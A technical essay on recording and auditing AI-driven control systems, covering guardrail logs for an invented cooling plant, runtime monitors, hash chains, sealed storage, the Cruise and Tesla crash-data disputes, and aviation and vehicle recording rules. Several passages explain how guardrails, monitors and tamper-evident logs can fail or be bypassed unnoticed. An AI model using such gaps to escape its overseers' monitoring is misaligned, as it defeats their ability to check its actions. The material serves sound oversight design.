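| Duration | Filter changed four decisions in a row, 16:10 to 16:25; air in the guardrail zone until 16:50 |
| Human override | 16:27: operator on shift switched to the rule-based controller. Reason: doors open for a server delivery. AI control resumed at 17:05 |

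The software can write most of the entry immediately, but it has to add the outcome, the duration and any override later, in linked entries, each with its own timestamp.

The air reached 26.4 °C, although the filter's target was 26.3 °C. The operator should record this as a forecast error and count a violation only at 27 °C, because the filter recalculates its own limit at every decision. Repeated errors in the same direction mean that the filter needs a larger allowance.

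The log should contain the highest temperature reading in each interval. If the air rose above 27 °C at 16:12 and fell below it again by 16:15, a log with one reading per decision would not show it.

Or's formula for such a record includes the observations, the proposed action, the estimated state, the constraints, the supporting evidence, the decision and any fallback. He distinguishes five decisions: authorise, modify, block, fall back and escalate to a person. A fixed list makes the entries easier to count than if each engineer described events in their own words.

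### Zone entries, interventions, violations and failures

One word such as "alarm" can hide four different events.

| Event | What happened in the invented plant | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Zone entry | The air reached 26 °C | The plant is running close to its limit, perhaps as intended |
| Intervention | The filter changed 15.0 °C to 14.6 °C | The policy proposed something the guardrail did not allow |
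| Violation | The air reached 27.1 °C | The limit did not hold, whatever the reason |
| Guardrail failure | The filter stopped running, or passed a command that its own rule forbids | The protection was missing, whether or not the plant needed it |

Any of these can occur without the others. In normal driving, the rover's network could not command more than 1 metre per second, so the speed limits in the outer two zones had no effect when the rover entered them. If the invented plant's filter crashes on a cool night, the guardrail has failed even though the air never gets above 23 °C.

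Failures of this last kind are the easiest to overlook. An operator can look for them by rerunning the guardrail's check on the logged inputs and comparing the results with what the guardrail did at the time. This requires a log entry for every decision, including those the guardrail passed unchanged. If the log contains only interventions, a day without entries could mean that the policy proposed nothing risky or that the guardrail was not running.

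### Testing a learned safety certificate during operation

Anyone can check the formula for the margin, h = 27 − T, but for a robot arm, engineers may train a neural network to supply the safety function, known as a barrier certificate. The function assigns each state a number, B, which is at least 1 outside the safe region. If B does not rise on average from one step to the next, a run that starts at B = 0.05 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever leaving the safe region. This guarantee does not hold if the network learned the function badly or the robot has changed since training.

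Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, propose a way to test the certificate while the system runs. Each run starts with a score of 1. After every step, the monitor multiplies the score by

1 + b × (change in B)

where b is a stake that it sets before it observes the change. With b = 2, a rise of 0.1 in B multiplies the score by 1.2, and a fall of 0.1 multiplies it by 0.8. The stake drops to zero when B has recently been falling. If the certificate is valid, the score cannot grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5 percent. An operator can therefore check the score after every step without raising the false-alarm rate above that figure.

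In simulations with two valid certificates, the monitor stayed well within this limit, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.9 percent from any of 1,000 starting states. The team then tested the monitor on a robot arm with a learned policy and introduced faults, such as rotating its movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. Without a stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs (46 percent). Stopping the arm when the monitor raised an alarm reduced this to 19 runs (11 percent).

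These results depend on a setting that triggers alarms earlier but raises the theoretical limit on false alarms from 10 to about 27 percent, though no alarms occurred in fault-free runs. With the limit kept at 10 percent, the arm left the workspace in 22 percent of the faulty runs. Some faults pushed it out within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence. Stopping the arm also did not help it complete its task, which it did in 12 of the faulty runs without the stop and in 10 with it.

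An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate may be wrong, not necessarily that the system is in danger. In one simulated system, the team added a disturbance that invalidated the certificate. The monitor then raised alarms in 47 percent of a million runs, but none of those runs became unsafe. The log should therefore have a separate event type for evidence against the guardrail's assumptions. Recording these alarms as violations would make the safety record look worse than it is, and nobody would repair the certificate if they were recorded as false alarms.

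### Safety checks and savings in data-centre cooling

Google's 2018 system combined several of these designs. Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, including the second check on site and the operators' option to leave AI control. The system also discarded low-confidence actions. Software continuously monitored for violations and, if one occurred, moved the plant gradually to a neutral state to avoid sudden changes. The cloud software and the plant stayed in constant communication.

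Energy used per unit of cooling improved by 12 percent at first and by about 30 percent after nine months. Both figures are relative to the plant's performance before AI control, and Gamble and Gao describe no controlled trial, so changes in weather, load or equipment could account for part of the improvement.

Luo and colleagues designed a stronger test. They alternated daily between the learned controller and the rule-based one for three months at each of their two buildings. They excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and building loads. This comparison produced the savings of 9 and 13 percent, and the learned controller met its constraints about as often as the rule-based one. It saved less in hot weather and at high load, when equipment ran near capacity, so the average is a poor guide to the hours when a guardrail matters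 most. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* treats the evidence as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting deployment.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent deployment. A system trained on a commercial data centre's past records controlled the fans and water valves of the centre's air-cooling units. Over 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14 to 21 percent of cooling energy without violating any safety or operational constraint. The team compared it with other methods on a separate test installation of 22 servers, because violations are unacceptable in a working data centre.

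Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) cautions that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. Guardrail records can make these figures easier to interpret. If a plant returns to its old controller whenever the hall gets hot, and the analysis covers only the hours under AI control, the savings will look larger than they are. The operator should therefore publish the savings with the number of hours under each controller and the reason for each switch.

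### Two days without a violation

The 2,000 hours without a violation amount to about 83 days. Even if each day counts as an independent test, that record is statistically compatible with a violation about once every 28 days. Violations are too rare to show quickly whether a plant is becoming less safe, so operators also need to count how often it comes close to a safety limit.

Here are two days at the invented plant.

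| | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 288 | 288 |
| Violations | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | 2 (0.7%) | 90 (31%) |
| Separate episodes | 2 | 3 |
| Smallest margin to 27 °C | 0.8 °C | 0.1 °C |

On Thursday the guardrail changed almost a third of the policy's decisions, and a forecast error of slightly more than 0.1 °C at the wrong moment could have caused a violation. A report that counted only violations would still show both days as equally safe. Something had probably changed in the policy, the plant or the weather, and the operator can look for it before a violation occurs.

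The count of 90 interventions means little without the number of decisions the policy made. If the policy made only 120 decisions on Thursday and the rule-based controller made the rest, the guardrail changed 75 percent of the policy's proposals. The number of episodes also matters, because 90 interventions in three long runs could have three causes, while 90 scattered ones suggest that the policy constantly pushes against the limit.

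Comparisons of intervention rates also need similar conditions. A rate of 31 percent may be normal on a 34 °C day but would be alarming on a mild one. Luo and colleagues compared energy use only between hours with similar temperatures and loads, and the same method would work for interventions.

The guardrail's settings affect the intervention rate. If someone raises γ from 0.3 to 0.5, the filter allows 26.5 °C after 26.0 °C, and the proposal at 16:10 passes unchanged. The number of interventions then falls, even though the policy is no safer. A chart of the rate over time should therefore mark every change to the guardrail, or an engineer should recalculate the old decisions with the new settings.

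The rate of guardrail interventions depends on more than the policy. It can be low because the guardrail has stopped running, or high because the constraints are too tight, as some of Luo and colleagues' were. It is therefore useful to compare the rate with how often the guardrail would have changed the old controller's commands under the same conditions.

Operators can start collecting such figures before the learned system controls anything. *LC-Opt* (2025), which introduces a simulated benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the new system receives live data but only logs its decisions. Running the guardrail on those decisions would give only a first estimate of the intervention rate, because the plant never carries them out and later readings reflect the old controller's choices.

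### Overrides

A person can override the policy by taking control, or override the guardrail by changing or disabling a limit. Operators should record which of these happened, because only overriding the guardrail reduces the plant's protection.

In Luo and colleagues' trials, control returned automatically to the rule-based system if the learned controller exceeded a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action. The AI team or the building management company could also switch the learned controller off if they were uncomfortable with its recommendations. After a manual exit, someone at the company had to switch AI control back on by hand. The log therefore needs a reason for both the exit and the return, because an operator might resume AI control after a fault is fixed or only because the shift has changed.

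The reason someone gives for an override helps developers even when it is mistaken. Luo and colleagues traced some faults in their data only after noticing that the building had dropped out of AI control. A short list of reasons, such as a suspected sensor fault, maintenance, a drill or discomfort with a recommendation, makes overrides easy to count. A free-text field can hold details such as the open doors at 16:27.

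Changes to a limit need a stricter entry that records the old and new values, who approved the change, the reason and an expiry time. Suppose an engineer raises the invented plant's limit from 27 °C to 28 °C for two hours to test a chiller, and the air reaches 27.4 °C. Software that checks only the active limit will report no violation. It should compare each reading with both the original and temporary limits and log the results, so that a reader can see that the air exceeded 27 °C and that someone had permitted it. The expiry time also lets a reader see if nobody restored the original limit when they should have.

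### Is "guardrail" the right word?

University of York's *New white paper* (2024) questions whether the term "guardrails" is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk, especially for general-purpose AI. A road builder can see where a barrier is needed, but nobody can see where an AI system's limits should lie, and the term may suggest that someone has already worked this out.

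*Do we need to stop talking about ‘AI guardrails’?* (2026) describes a staff debate at the digital agency dxw. The argument for dropping the term was that a physical guardrail is fairly predictable, and when it fails, people can usually see the damage and where it gave way. A software guardrail can fail without leaving such visible evidence, which is another reason to log every check. Staff also discussed whether the metaphor is useful because it helps clients understand the idea of safety.

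Another reply is that the criticism is weaker for physical plants, because "no warmer than 27 °C" is far more definite than "no harmful answers" and operators can check it with a thermometer. The word does little harm if each use of it refers to a stated limit, a measurement and an action.

But Luo and colleagues' experience supports the York criticism even for cooling plants. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable but found it very hard to list every constraint in advance. Disagreement between sensors added to the difficulty. In one building, the supply water was limited to 45 °F, but a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which still met the limit. A guardrail that capped the chiller's setting at 45 °F would have blocked this permissible action. If the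 chiller's sensor had instead read 2 °F too low, the same cap would have allowed supply water at 47 °F.

Whether a system has crossed a numerical limit depends on where the measurement is taken. A server hall can average 25 °C while the air at one rack is 28 °C. Some recent cooling research checks the temperature at each rack instead of assuming it is uniform. For every limit, the design record should state which sensor the guardrail uses, why the value was chosen and who can change it.

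## How much must be kept, and what makes the record trustworthy?

A log can miss a breach because of when the sensor takes its readings, as well as where. Suppose the invented plant stores its inlet temperature every five minutes, and the air rises above 27 °C for two seconds at a random moment. The chance that a reading falls within those two seconds is 2 in 300, or about 0.7 percent. Even after 100 such breaches, the chance that the log contains at least one of them is only about even.

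Storing every reading more often takes far more space. The plant records 2,000 readings of eight bytes each every five minutes, which comes to 4.6 MB a day before timestamps and labels, or 1.7 GB a year. Recording them every second would produce 1.4 GB a day. But only a few of these readings relate to a hard limit, and storing one of them, the inlet temperature, every second takes just 0.7 MB a day. Storing only its highest value in each five-minute interval takes 2.3 kB a day but doesn't show how long a breach lasted. Neither method helps if the thermometer takes half a minute to respond to warmer air.

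### Continuous, triggered and buffered recording

The plant generates under 2 GB of data a year, so it can record continuously and delete nothing. A vehicle usually can't do the same. If its cameras, radar and lidar produce 1 GB a second, that adds up to 3.6 TB an hour, or 28.8 TB in an eight-hour day.

Event-triggered recording saves space by starting only when something happens, such as hard braking, but it loses the seconds before the event, which often contain the cause. A rolling buffer keeps those seconds by writing the newest data over the oldest, so the recorder always holds, say, the last 20 seconds. When a trigger fires, the recorder adds the next 10 seconds and copies the whole window to permanent storage.

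| Method | Storage for the vehicle | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | 28.8 TB per eight-hour day | Only what happens between samples |
| Event-triggered | 10 GB for the 10 seconds after each event | The lead-up, and events that set off no trigger |
| Rolling buffer | 30 GB for each 30-second window | Everything outside the window, and events that set off no trigger |

Ten buffered windows a day would take 300 GB, about 1 percent of the continuous recording. But some causes go back further than 30 seconds. In the Tempe crash, such a window would have covered the software's changing labels but not the driver's inattention earlier in the trip. Other causes, such as dirt building up in a heat exchanger, develop over weeks.

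An operator can combine the methods by buffering the raw sensor data and continuously recording the intermediate outputs, commands and guardrail checks. At an assumed 100 kB per second, the continuous recording adds only 2.9 GB per eight-hour day.

### What triggers miss

A trigger inside the control software fires only when that software detects a problem. In the silent failures that Or describes, the runtime check authorises an action it should have stopped. A recorder that saves data only when the guardrail changes or blocks an action would therefore miss these failures unless a later event triggered it.

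The resulting archive is also misleading. Suppose a fleet of vehicles has 100 near misses and the software detects the hazard in 80 of them. The archive then contains only those 80, so a developer who uses it to measure the detection rate gets 100 percent instead of 80. Retraining on the archive doesn't help with the other 20 either, because it contains no examples of them.

Software can also detect an event but misclassify it. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian in San Francisco. According to Fortune (2024), the car stopped after detecting her but classified the crash as a side impact, so it began to pull over with her underneath. Cruise's systems saved and prioritised the data because any collision triggered this. A recorder that kept long recordings only of crashes the software rated as severe might have saved much less.

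Triggers from outside the software reduce the bias. An accelerometer responds to an impact even if the software fails to detect it, and passengers or bystanders can report what they saw. But their reports arrive late, and the vehicle would need a 600 GB buffer to keep the data until a complaint comes in ten minutes later.

The operator can also save windows at random. One 30-second window an hour, out of 120, takes 30 GB. If people or a separate program check these windows, the operator can estimate how often the software misses something across all driving, because it knows how likely each window was to be saved. The estimate is rough for rare errors. If 1,000 random windows contain no missed hazard, the true rate could still plausibly be 0.3 percent of windows, or about one every three hours of driving.

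Continuous recording avoids trigger bias, but it still repeats any error in the sensors.

### Replaying a decision

In a replay, an engineer feeds the stored inputs through the same software to reproduce a decision. This requires more than a copy of the sensor readings. If the replay reproduces the decision, she can change one input or setting and see whether the decision changes.

The inputs have to include everything that reached the software, in the order it arrived. If a reading came too late for the 14:05 decision, a replay that includes it gives the software information it did not have. If the software fetched a weather forecast from an outside service, the operator has to store the reply, since the service will return a different one next week. The recorder also needs to regularly save any internal state the software carries from one cycle to the next, such as the positions of moving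 objects it is tracking, along with all inputs since the last save.

The replay also needs the exact release, such as the invented plant's release 41, and the random seeds for any step that involves chance. Even then, results may differ slightly on another type of processor. The operator should state in advance how close the results must be to count as a match, such as within 0.01 °C for a forecast.

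Clock errors are easy to overlook. A car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so if the camera and lidar clocks differ by that much, a replay can place one stationary object at two different distances. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day. Computers need to synchronise with a common reference, and the log should include the offset they measured each time. Time zones also cause errors. Investigators of the Cruise crash had to convert the company's internal messages from universal time, which was seven hours ahead of San Francisco.

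Operators should test whether they can replay decisions from the log before an accident requires it. The hypothetical plant could rerun all 288 decisions every night. If only 287 match the originals, the log is probably missing something that affected the other one.

Replay works best for one decision at a time. If an engineer changes λ and the software now chooses colder water at 14:05, the stored readings from 14:10 onwards no longer apply. To test later decisions, she needs a simulator and has to accept its errors.

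### Hash chains and signatures

A replay can also fail because someone altered the log. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Each entry comes with a fingerprint that the software computes from the entry's contents and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

H is the hash function. If someone changes 26.2 °C at 14:20 to 25.9 °C, the 14:20 fingerprint no longer matches. If they recompute it, the 14:25 fingerprint no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

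Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute the chain, which takes a fraction of a second for a day's entries. The operator therefore has to send the latest fingerprint regularly to someone outside its control, such as an insurer or a regulator. Once the outsider has Monday's final fingerprint, nobody can change Monday's entries unnoticed. A change made before midnight on Monday would still go undetected, so sending a fingerprint every hour is better. A typical fingerprint is 32 bytes long, and the recipient can't read the log from it.

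A digital signature ties the entries to a particular device. The recorder signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that the signer had the secret key, but not that the entry is true. If the key is on the controller, an intruder who takes over the controller can sign false entries. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant chip makes it hard to copy, but the chip will still sign whatever the controller sends it.

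Above all, neither method can prove that the software logged every event. If a fault or a person removes the 14:20 entry before it enters the chain, the chain runs from 14:15 to 14:25 and every fingerprint is still correct. A fixed schedule helps because a reader who expects 288 entries and finds 287 knows that one is missing. But violations have no schedule, so a day with an unlogged violation looks the same as a safe day. This is another reason to include the guardrail's check and the highest temperature in every scheduled entry.

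### A recorder separate from the controller

If the controller writes its own log, one fault can affect both its decisions and the record of them. A separate recorder has its own power supply and clock, and storage that the controller cannot erase. It copies signals directly from the sensors and equipment, so it doesn't depend on the controller's summary. A one-way link to the recorder prevents a fault or an intruder there from affecting the plant.

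Operators of the invented plant could start by adding a second inlet thermometer with its own battery and memory. It would keep measuring if the controller crashed at 14:12. Someone could also check which thermometer was wrong if their readings began to diverge.

A recorder can be more or less independent of the system it monitors. If it copies the signal from a faulty sensor, it records the same error. It also usually belongs to the operator, who can unplug it. Sending a short message to an outsider every few minutes would at least reveal when the recorder had stopped. The best check is often a record made by someone with no stake in the result, as the streaming service's records were in Tempe.

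### Cruise and the San Francisco crash

Two disputes show that outsiders may not learn what a recording contains, even when the recording is good. The first followed the Cruise crash on 2 October 2023. A human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. The most detailed account of what happened next is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission.

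Cruise had a 14-second video within minutes, but it did not show the dragging. The company gave police a copy in exchange for permission to take the car back to its own premises instead of having it impounded. The full 45-second video became available at 2:14 a.m. The software had processed it ahead of the other data but alerted no one until all the data had uploaded, at 6:28 a.m. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer told colleagues he had worked out from other data that the car had probably moved with the woman underneath it.

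More than 100 Cruise employees had been told about the dragging by the time the company met officials later that day. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer considered the movement the "biggest issue candidly". Staff still decided to play the full video, let it "speak for itself", and explain the dragging only if someone asked. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. The road safety regulator, NHTSA, received a copy within hours. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption and discussed the dragging. Cruise gave reporters a shorter video that ended before the car hit the woman. It kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even after senior staff knew otherwise.

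The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. The department said that Cruise had not shown it footage of the dragging and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise employees maintained that they had played the full video. A forensic review could not determine which video the department saw. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead, but blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

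That conclusion has limits, because Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview any of the regulators. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors. He also points out that Cruise's 30-day written report to NHTSA did mention the dragging, so the company's written and spoken accounts differed.

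The access records were incomplete as well. A contractor had photographed a trail of blood, and his pictures were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. Investigators could tell who had opened the database but not who had looked at those pictures, which an access log for each file would have shown. For the meetings, Cruise could have sent each agency the video file with its fingerprint and a written list of the car's movements. That would have established what it had disclosed, and no one would have had to spot the dragging in one of nine small video panes.

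### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The second dispute was over whether Tesla had the data at all. On 25 April 2019 a Tesla Model S using the Autopilot driver-assistance system ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains how the crash data went missing.

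After a crash, the car's computer normally gathers its data into a package called a snapshot, compresses it and sends it to Tesla. Tesla's system unpacks the files, distributes them across its servers and indexes them by the IDs of the car's Autopilot computer and the trip. Engineers can use the snapshot to make an "augmented video" showing what the car detected and commanded.

Benavides's family asked for this material in May 2023. Tesla searched for both identifiers, found neither and concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. It told the court in May 2024 that it had produced all the data it had. In August the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol, and their experts recovered the complete snapshot. They also found that the car had sent it to Tesla. Electrek (2025), citing the trial transcripts, puts the upload at about three minutes after the collision.

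The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to destroy it. Tesla called its failure to produce the data a reasonable mistake or, at worst, negligence. In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had the snapshot all along and was negligent in not finding it, but she was not persuaded that the company withheld it on purpose. She refused to decide the case against Tesla as a penalty and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' related costs. Electrek accuses Tesla of lying and a cover-up, which goes further than her ruling.

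That August, a jury found Tesla 33 percent to blame and ordered it to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2025). We don't know how much the evidence about Tesla's data handling affected the verdict. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that this evidence was irrelevant and had prejudiced the jury. According to Tesla, the jury had already heard it when the judge ruled that it could not justify punitive damages, and the judge then let the plaintiffs cite it as a sign that Tesla knew its product was defective.

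Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of three states, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes the Chamber's brief as concerning product liability and the size of the award. The court may therefore decide the appeal without ruling on the data.

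The plaintiffs found the missing snapshot, which a hash chain would not have revealed, because a second copy had survived for more than five years in hardware that the police were holding. In San Francisco, by contrast, Cruise took its car back within hours.

### Reasons to keep less

The main argument for keeping more data is that nobody knows in advance what will matter. More data can also help the operator. Tesla's defence relied on records of four visual warnings and an audible alert in the 75 seconds before the crash, and of the driver's foot on the accelerator. A 30-second buffer might have lost some of these records.

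Cost is the simplest argument against keeping everything. A vehicle that recorded everything for eight hours a day would produce about 10,500 TB a year. At an assumed $10 per terabyte per month, storing the first year's data would cost about $105,000 a month. Large archives are also slower to process and harder to search.

Privacy is a stronger objection for vehicles than for cooling plants, because street cameras film people who never agreed to it. But even a plant's log can show how fast each employee reacts to alarms, and its load readings can show when customers run large jobs. Companies can also cite privacy as a reason to withhold facts. Interviewees told Quinn Emanuel that Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to show the media only four seconds of video to avoid displaying the woman's injuries. Cruise could have withheld the images to protect her and still stated in writing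 that the car had dragged her.

Trade secrecy raises a similar problem. Cruise published the engineering analysis of its crash with parts removed as confidential business information. A company has legitimate reasons to protect its model and settings from competitors, but outsiders can't tell whether a removed passage contains a trade secret or something embarrassing. A log that lists every threshold and sensor is also a security risk, because it would help an attacker push the plant past its limits without setting off an alarm.

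### Tiered access and sealed storage

Many of these objections concern who can read the data rather than whether it exists, so the operator can keep a detailed record and give each reader access to only part of it. The invented plant might use the following rules.

| Reader | Access | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Operator on shift | Live readings and guardrail actions | None |
| Developer | Readings, forecasts and interventions, with codes instead of staff names | The system logs every file opened |
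| Regulator | List of all files, number of violations, gaps in recording | Automatic every month |
| Investigator | Everything, including names and settings | After an incident |

Sealed storage protects the most sensitive part of the record. The recorder encrypts the data with a public key, so it can write to the archive but cannot read it. The operator, the regulator and an independent custodian each hold a share of the matching secret key, and any two of them can open the archive together. The operator therefore cannot read the data alone or block an investigation by withholding its share. If no incident occurs within a set period, which the law may prescribe, the holders destroy their shares and the data becomes unreadable. An incident report must automatically suspend this deadline.

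Fingerprints can also make redaction easier to trust. If the recorder computes a separate fingerprint for each field and seals the list of fingerprints, the operator can later hide an employee's name and still prove that the time, temperature and command are unchanged. The recorder has to mix a random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise anyone with a staff list could compute the fingerprint of every name and see which one matched.

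People can't ask for a sealed file unless they know it exists, so the list of files should not be sealed. Tesla controlled its index, and when a search of that index found nothing, the plaintiffs had no other list to check. If Tesla's server had automatically sent the car's owner a receipt with the snapshot's time and fingerprint, either side could have cited that receipt in May 2023.

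## What do laws and technical standards require?

Few laws specify exactly which values an operator must store. Most set a general aim, such as traceability, or list a few events to record for one kind of product. Operators of cars, aircraft and cooling plants can therefore have very different duties even when their systems use similar learned policies. Some of the most detailed texts are non-binding drafts or guidance.

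### Aviation guidance

EASA's 2024 concept paper (Issue 02) gives an unusually full description of what a learned system should record. It covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work with one as a team (Level 2). EASA states in the foreword that the paper is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but a company seeking approval for a system (the "applicant", in the paper's terms) can use it to prepare.

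The three purposes of recording differ in who uses the data and whether the recorder has to survive a crash.

| Purpose | Who uses the data | EASA's example | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe day-to-day use | The organisation that operates the system | Flight data monitoring, which airlines use to study routine flights | Not needed |
| Continuing safety assessment | The applicant | Checking whether real inputs have drifted from the ODD | Not needed |
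| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Flight data and cockpit voice recorders | Needed on aircraft |

EASA limits the last purpose to official safety investigations, which aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. One recorder can serve all three purposes.

Five objectives set out what the applicant should provide.

| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
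|---|---|
| EXP-05 | A monitor that checks whether inputs stay inside the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A monitor that checks whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | A monitor that checks whether confidence in the outputs stays at the specified level |
| EXP-08 | A record of the results from those three monitors |
| EXP-09 | Means to record and retrieve the data needed to explain, after an operation, how the system behaved and interacted with its user |

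For EXP-09, the paper lists five means of compliance that EASA expects to accept.

- **EXP-09-1:** Recording starts automatically, no later than the system itself, and continues for as long as the system operates.
- **EXP-09-2:** For routine monitoring, the data is sufficient to determine the nature, time and severity of each deviation from expected behaviour. It also allows people to reconstruct the inputs and outputs during the deviation (and before it, if possible) and to follow trends.
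- **EXP-09-3:** People entitled to the data get all of it in good time, with the tools to convert it into a readable form.
- **EXP-09-4:** For investigations, the data is sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs, find relevant unexpected behaviour, and identify when communication between the system and its user broke down. This may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation.
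- **EXP-09-5:** The recorder keeps its data for long periods without power. On an aircraft, it also needs crashworthy memory and a means for investigators to find it.

EXP-09-1 does not allow a recorder that starts only when something goes wrong. A table of ranges is not enough to meet EXP-05. If aviation guidance applied to the invented plant, its operator would need to detect a change in night-time load from 4 MW to 7 MW, even though both values are in range.

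The objectives are less clear about intermediate outputs, because EXP-09-4 refers to the inputs and outputs of "the AI-based system". For a car like the one in Tempe, the outputs would be braking and steering commands if the company's engineers treated the whole driving system as the AI-based system. If they treated only the object detector as that system, the outputs would be the changing labels that explained the crash. EXP-06 and EXP-07 apply to the learned component, so the log would at least contain the results of those checks. An applicant should therefore state the boundary of the AI-based system before deciding what to store.

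People also object to having their voices and workstations recorded. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that operators must not use pilots' data punitively or exploit it commercially. The association also wants people to be able to trace a system's decisions after a failure, and tiered access to the recordings could serve both aims.

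### Draft aviation rules

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on trustworthy AI. Its full title, as given in Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), mentions detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. In European aviation, means of compliance and guidance are not binding in themselves, since a company can show in another way that it meets the underlying law.

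The proposal keeps the general aim of Issue 02. EASA told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records for oversight and investigations. The proposal also adds a limit on how critical the first AI systems may be and a ban on certified systems learning during operation. Developers have to train a new version offline and introduce it through a documented change process.

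A system retrained daily, like Luo and colleagues' system, would fit this approach only if each day's version went through that process. The rule makes records easier to interpret because each decision comes from a fixed version, but it also makes a system slower to adapt when its surroundings change.

Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes the proposal's technical scope as data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning, for Levels 1 and 2. EASA's proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026 (EASA, 2026), adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which may run with no human user present.

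These additions affect what a record needs to contain. EXP-05 to EXP-09, for example, do not mention the reward function. At Level 3, there may also be no pilot whose memory can fill gaps in the log. A blog post on the opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system monitors in place of a person. Such a system resembles a guardrail, and investigators would need records of both systems' decisions.

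None of this was binding as of September 2026. EASA had closed the comment period on NPA 2025-07 in March but had not yet answered the comments, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is meant to connect the general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. Issue 03, which was open for comment until 12 August, is also guidance. The industry standard ED-324 was still in development in June, with a target of December 2026, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026).

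The binding duties are older and cover conventional flight recorders. EU air operations rules require large aeroplanes to carry these recorders and operators to preserve the recordings for 60 days after an accident, unless the investigating authority directs otherwise. The rules list the flight parameters to record but don't require a learned component's forecasts or confidence scores.

### The recorder for automated lane keeping

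UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, sets binding rules for automated lane keeping systems in road vehicles. These systems control a car's speed and position in its lane on motorways, and drivers must take over when the system signals them to. The regulation applies in countries that have adopted it, and the EU makes it compulsory through a list of UN regulations published on EUR-Lex.

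Each car needs a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), which records the following events:

- activation of the system
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the switch, steering, accelerator or brake
- a transition demand (a request that the driver take over) and its cause
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car brings itself to a safer state because the driver has not responded
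- a detected collision, or a signal that triggers the separate event data recorder
- a severe failure of the system, or a failure of the vehicle

For each event, the recorder stores the type, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to the nearest second. The software version in use must be identifiable. If several events share a time stamp, the record must preserve their order.

The regulation does not set one retention period for every country. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries first, subject to national law. The data must remain retrievable after a serious crash or a loss of the main power supply, and the manufacturer must protect it against manipulation. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* requires manufacturers to state how long the data lasts and how to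 download it.

*IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) gives two aims for the UN group that worked on these recorders: to help establish the cause of any crash, and to identify the status of the driving system and the driver. The event list serves the second aim well but is much less useful for establishing causes.

If the Tempe car had carried such a recorder, its log would have shown that the software was in control for about 19 minutes before the crash. The alarm and the operator's takeover were less than a fifth of a second apart, so they might have had the same time stamp. The log would not have included the changing labels, the predicted paths or the hold on braking.

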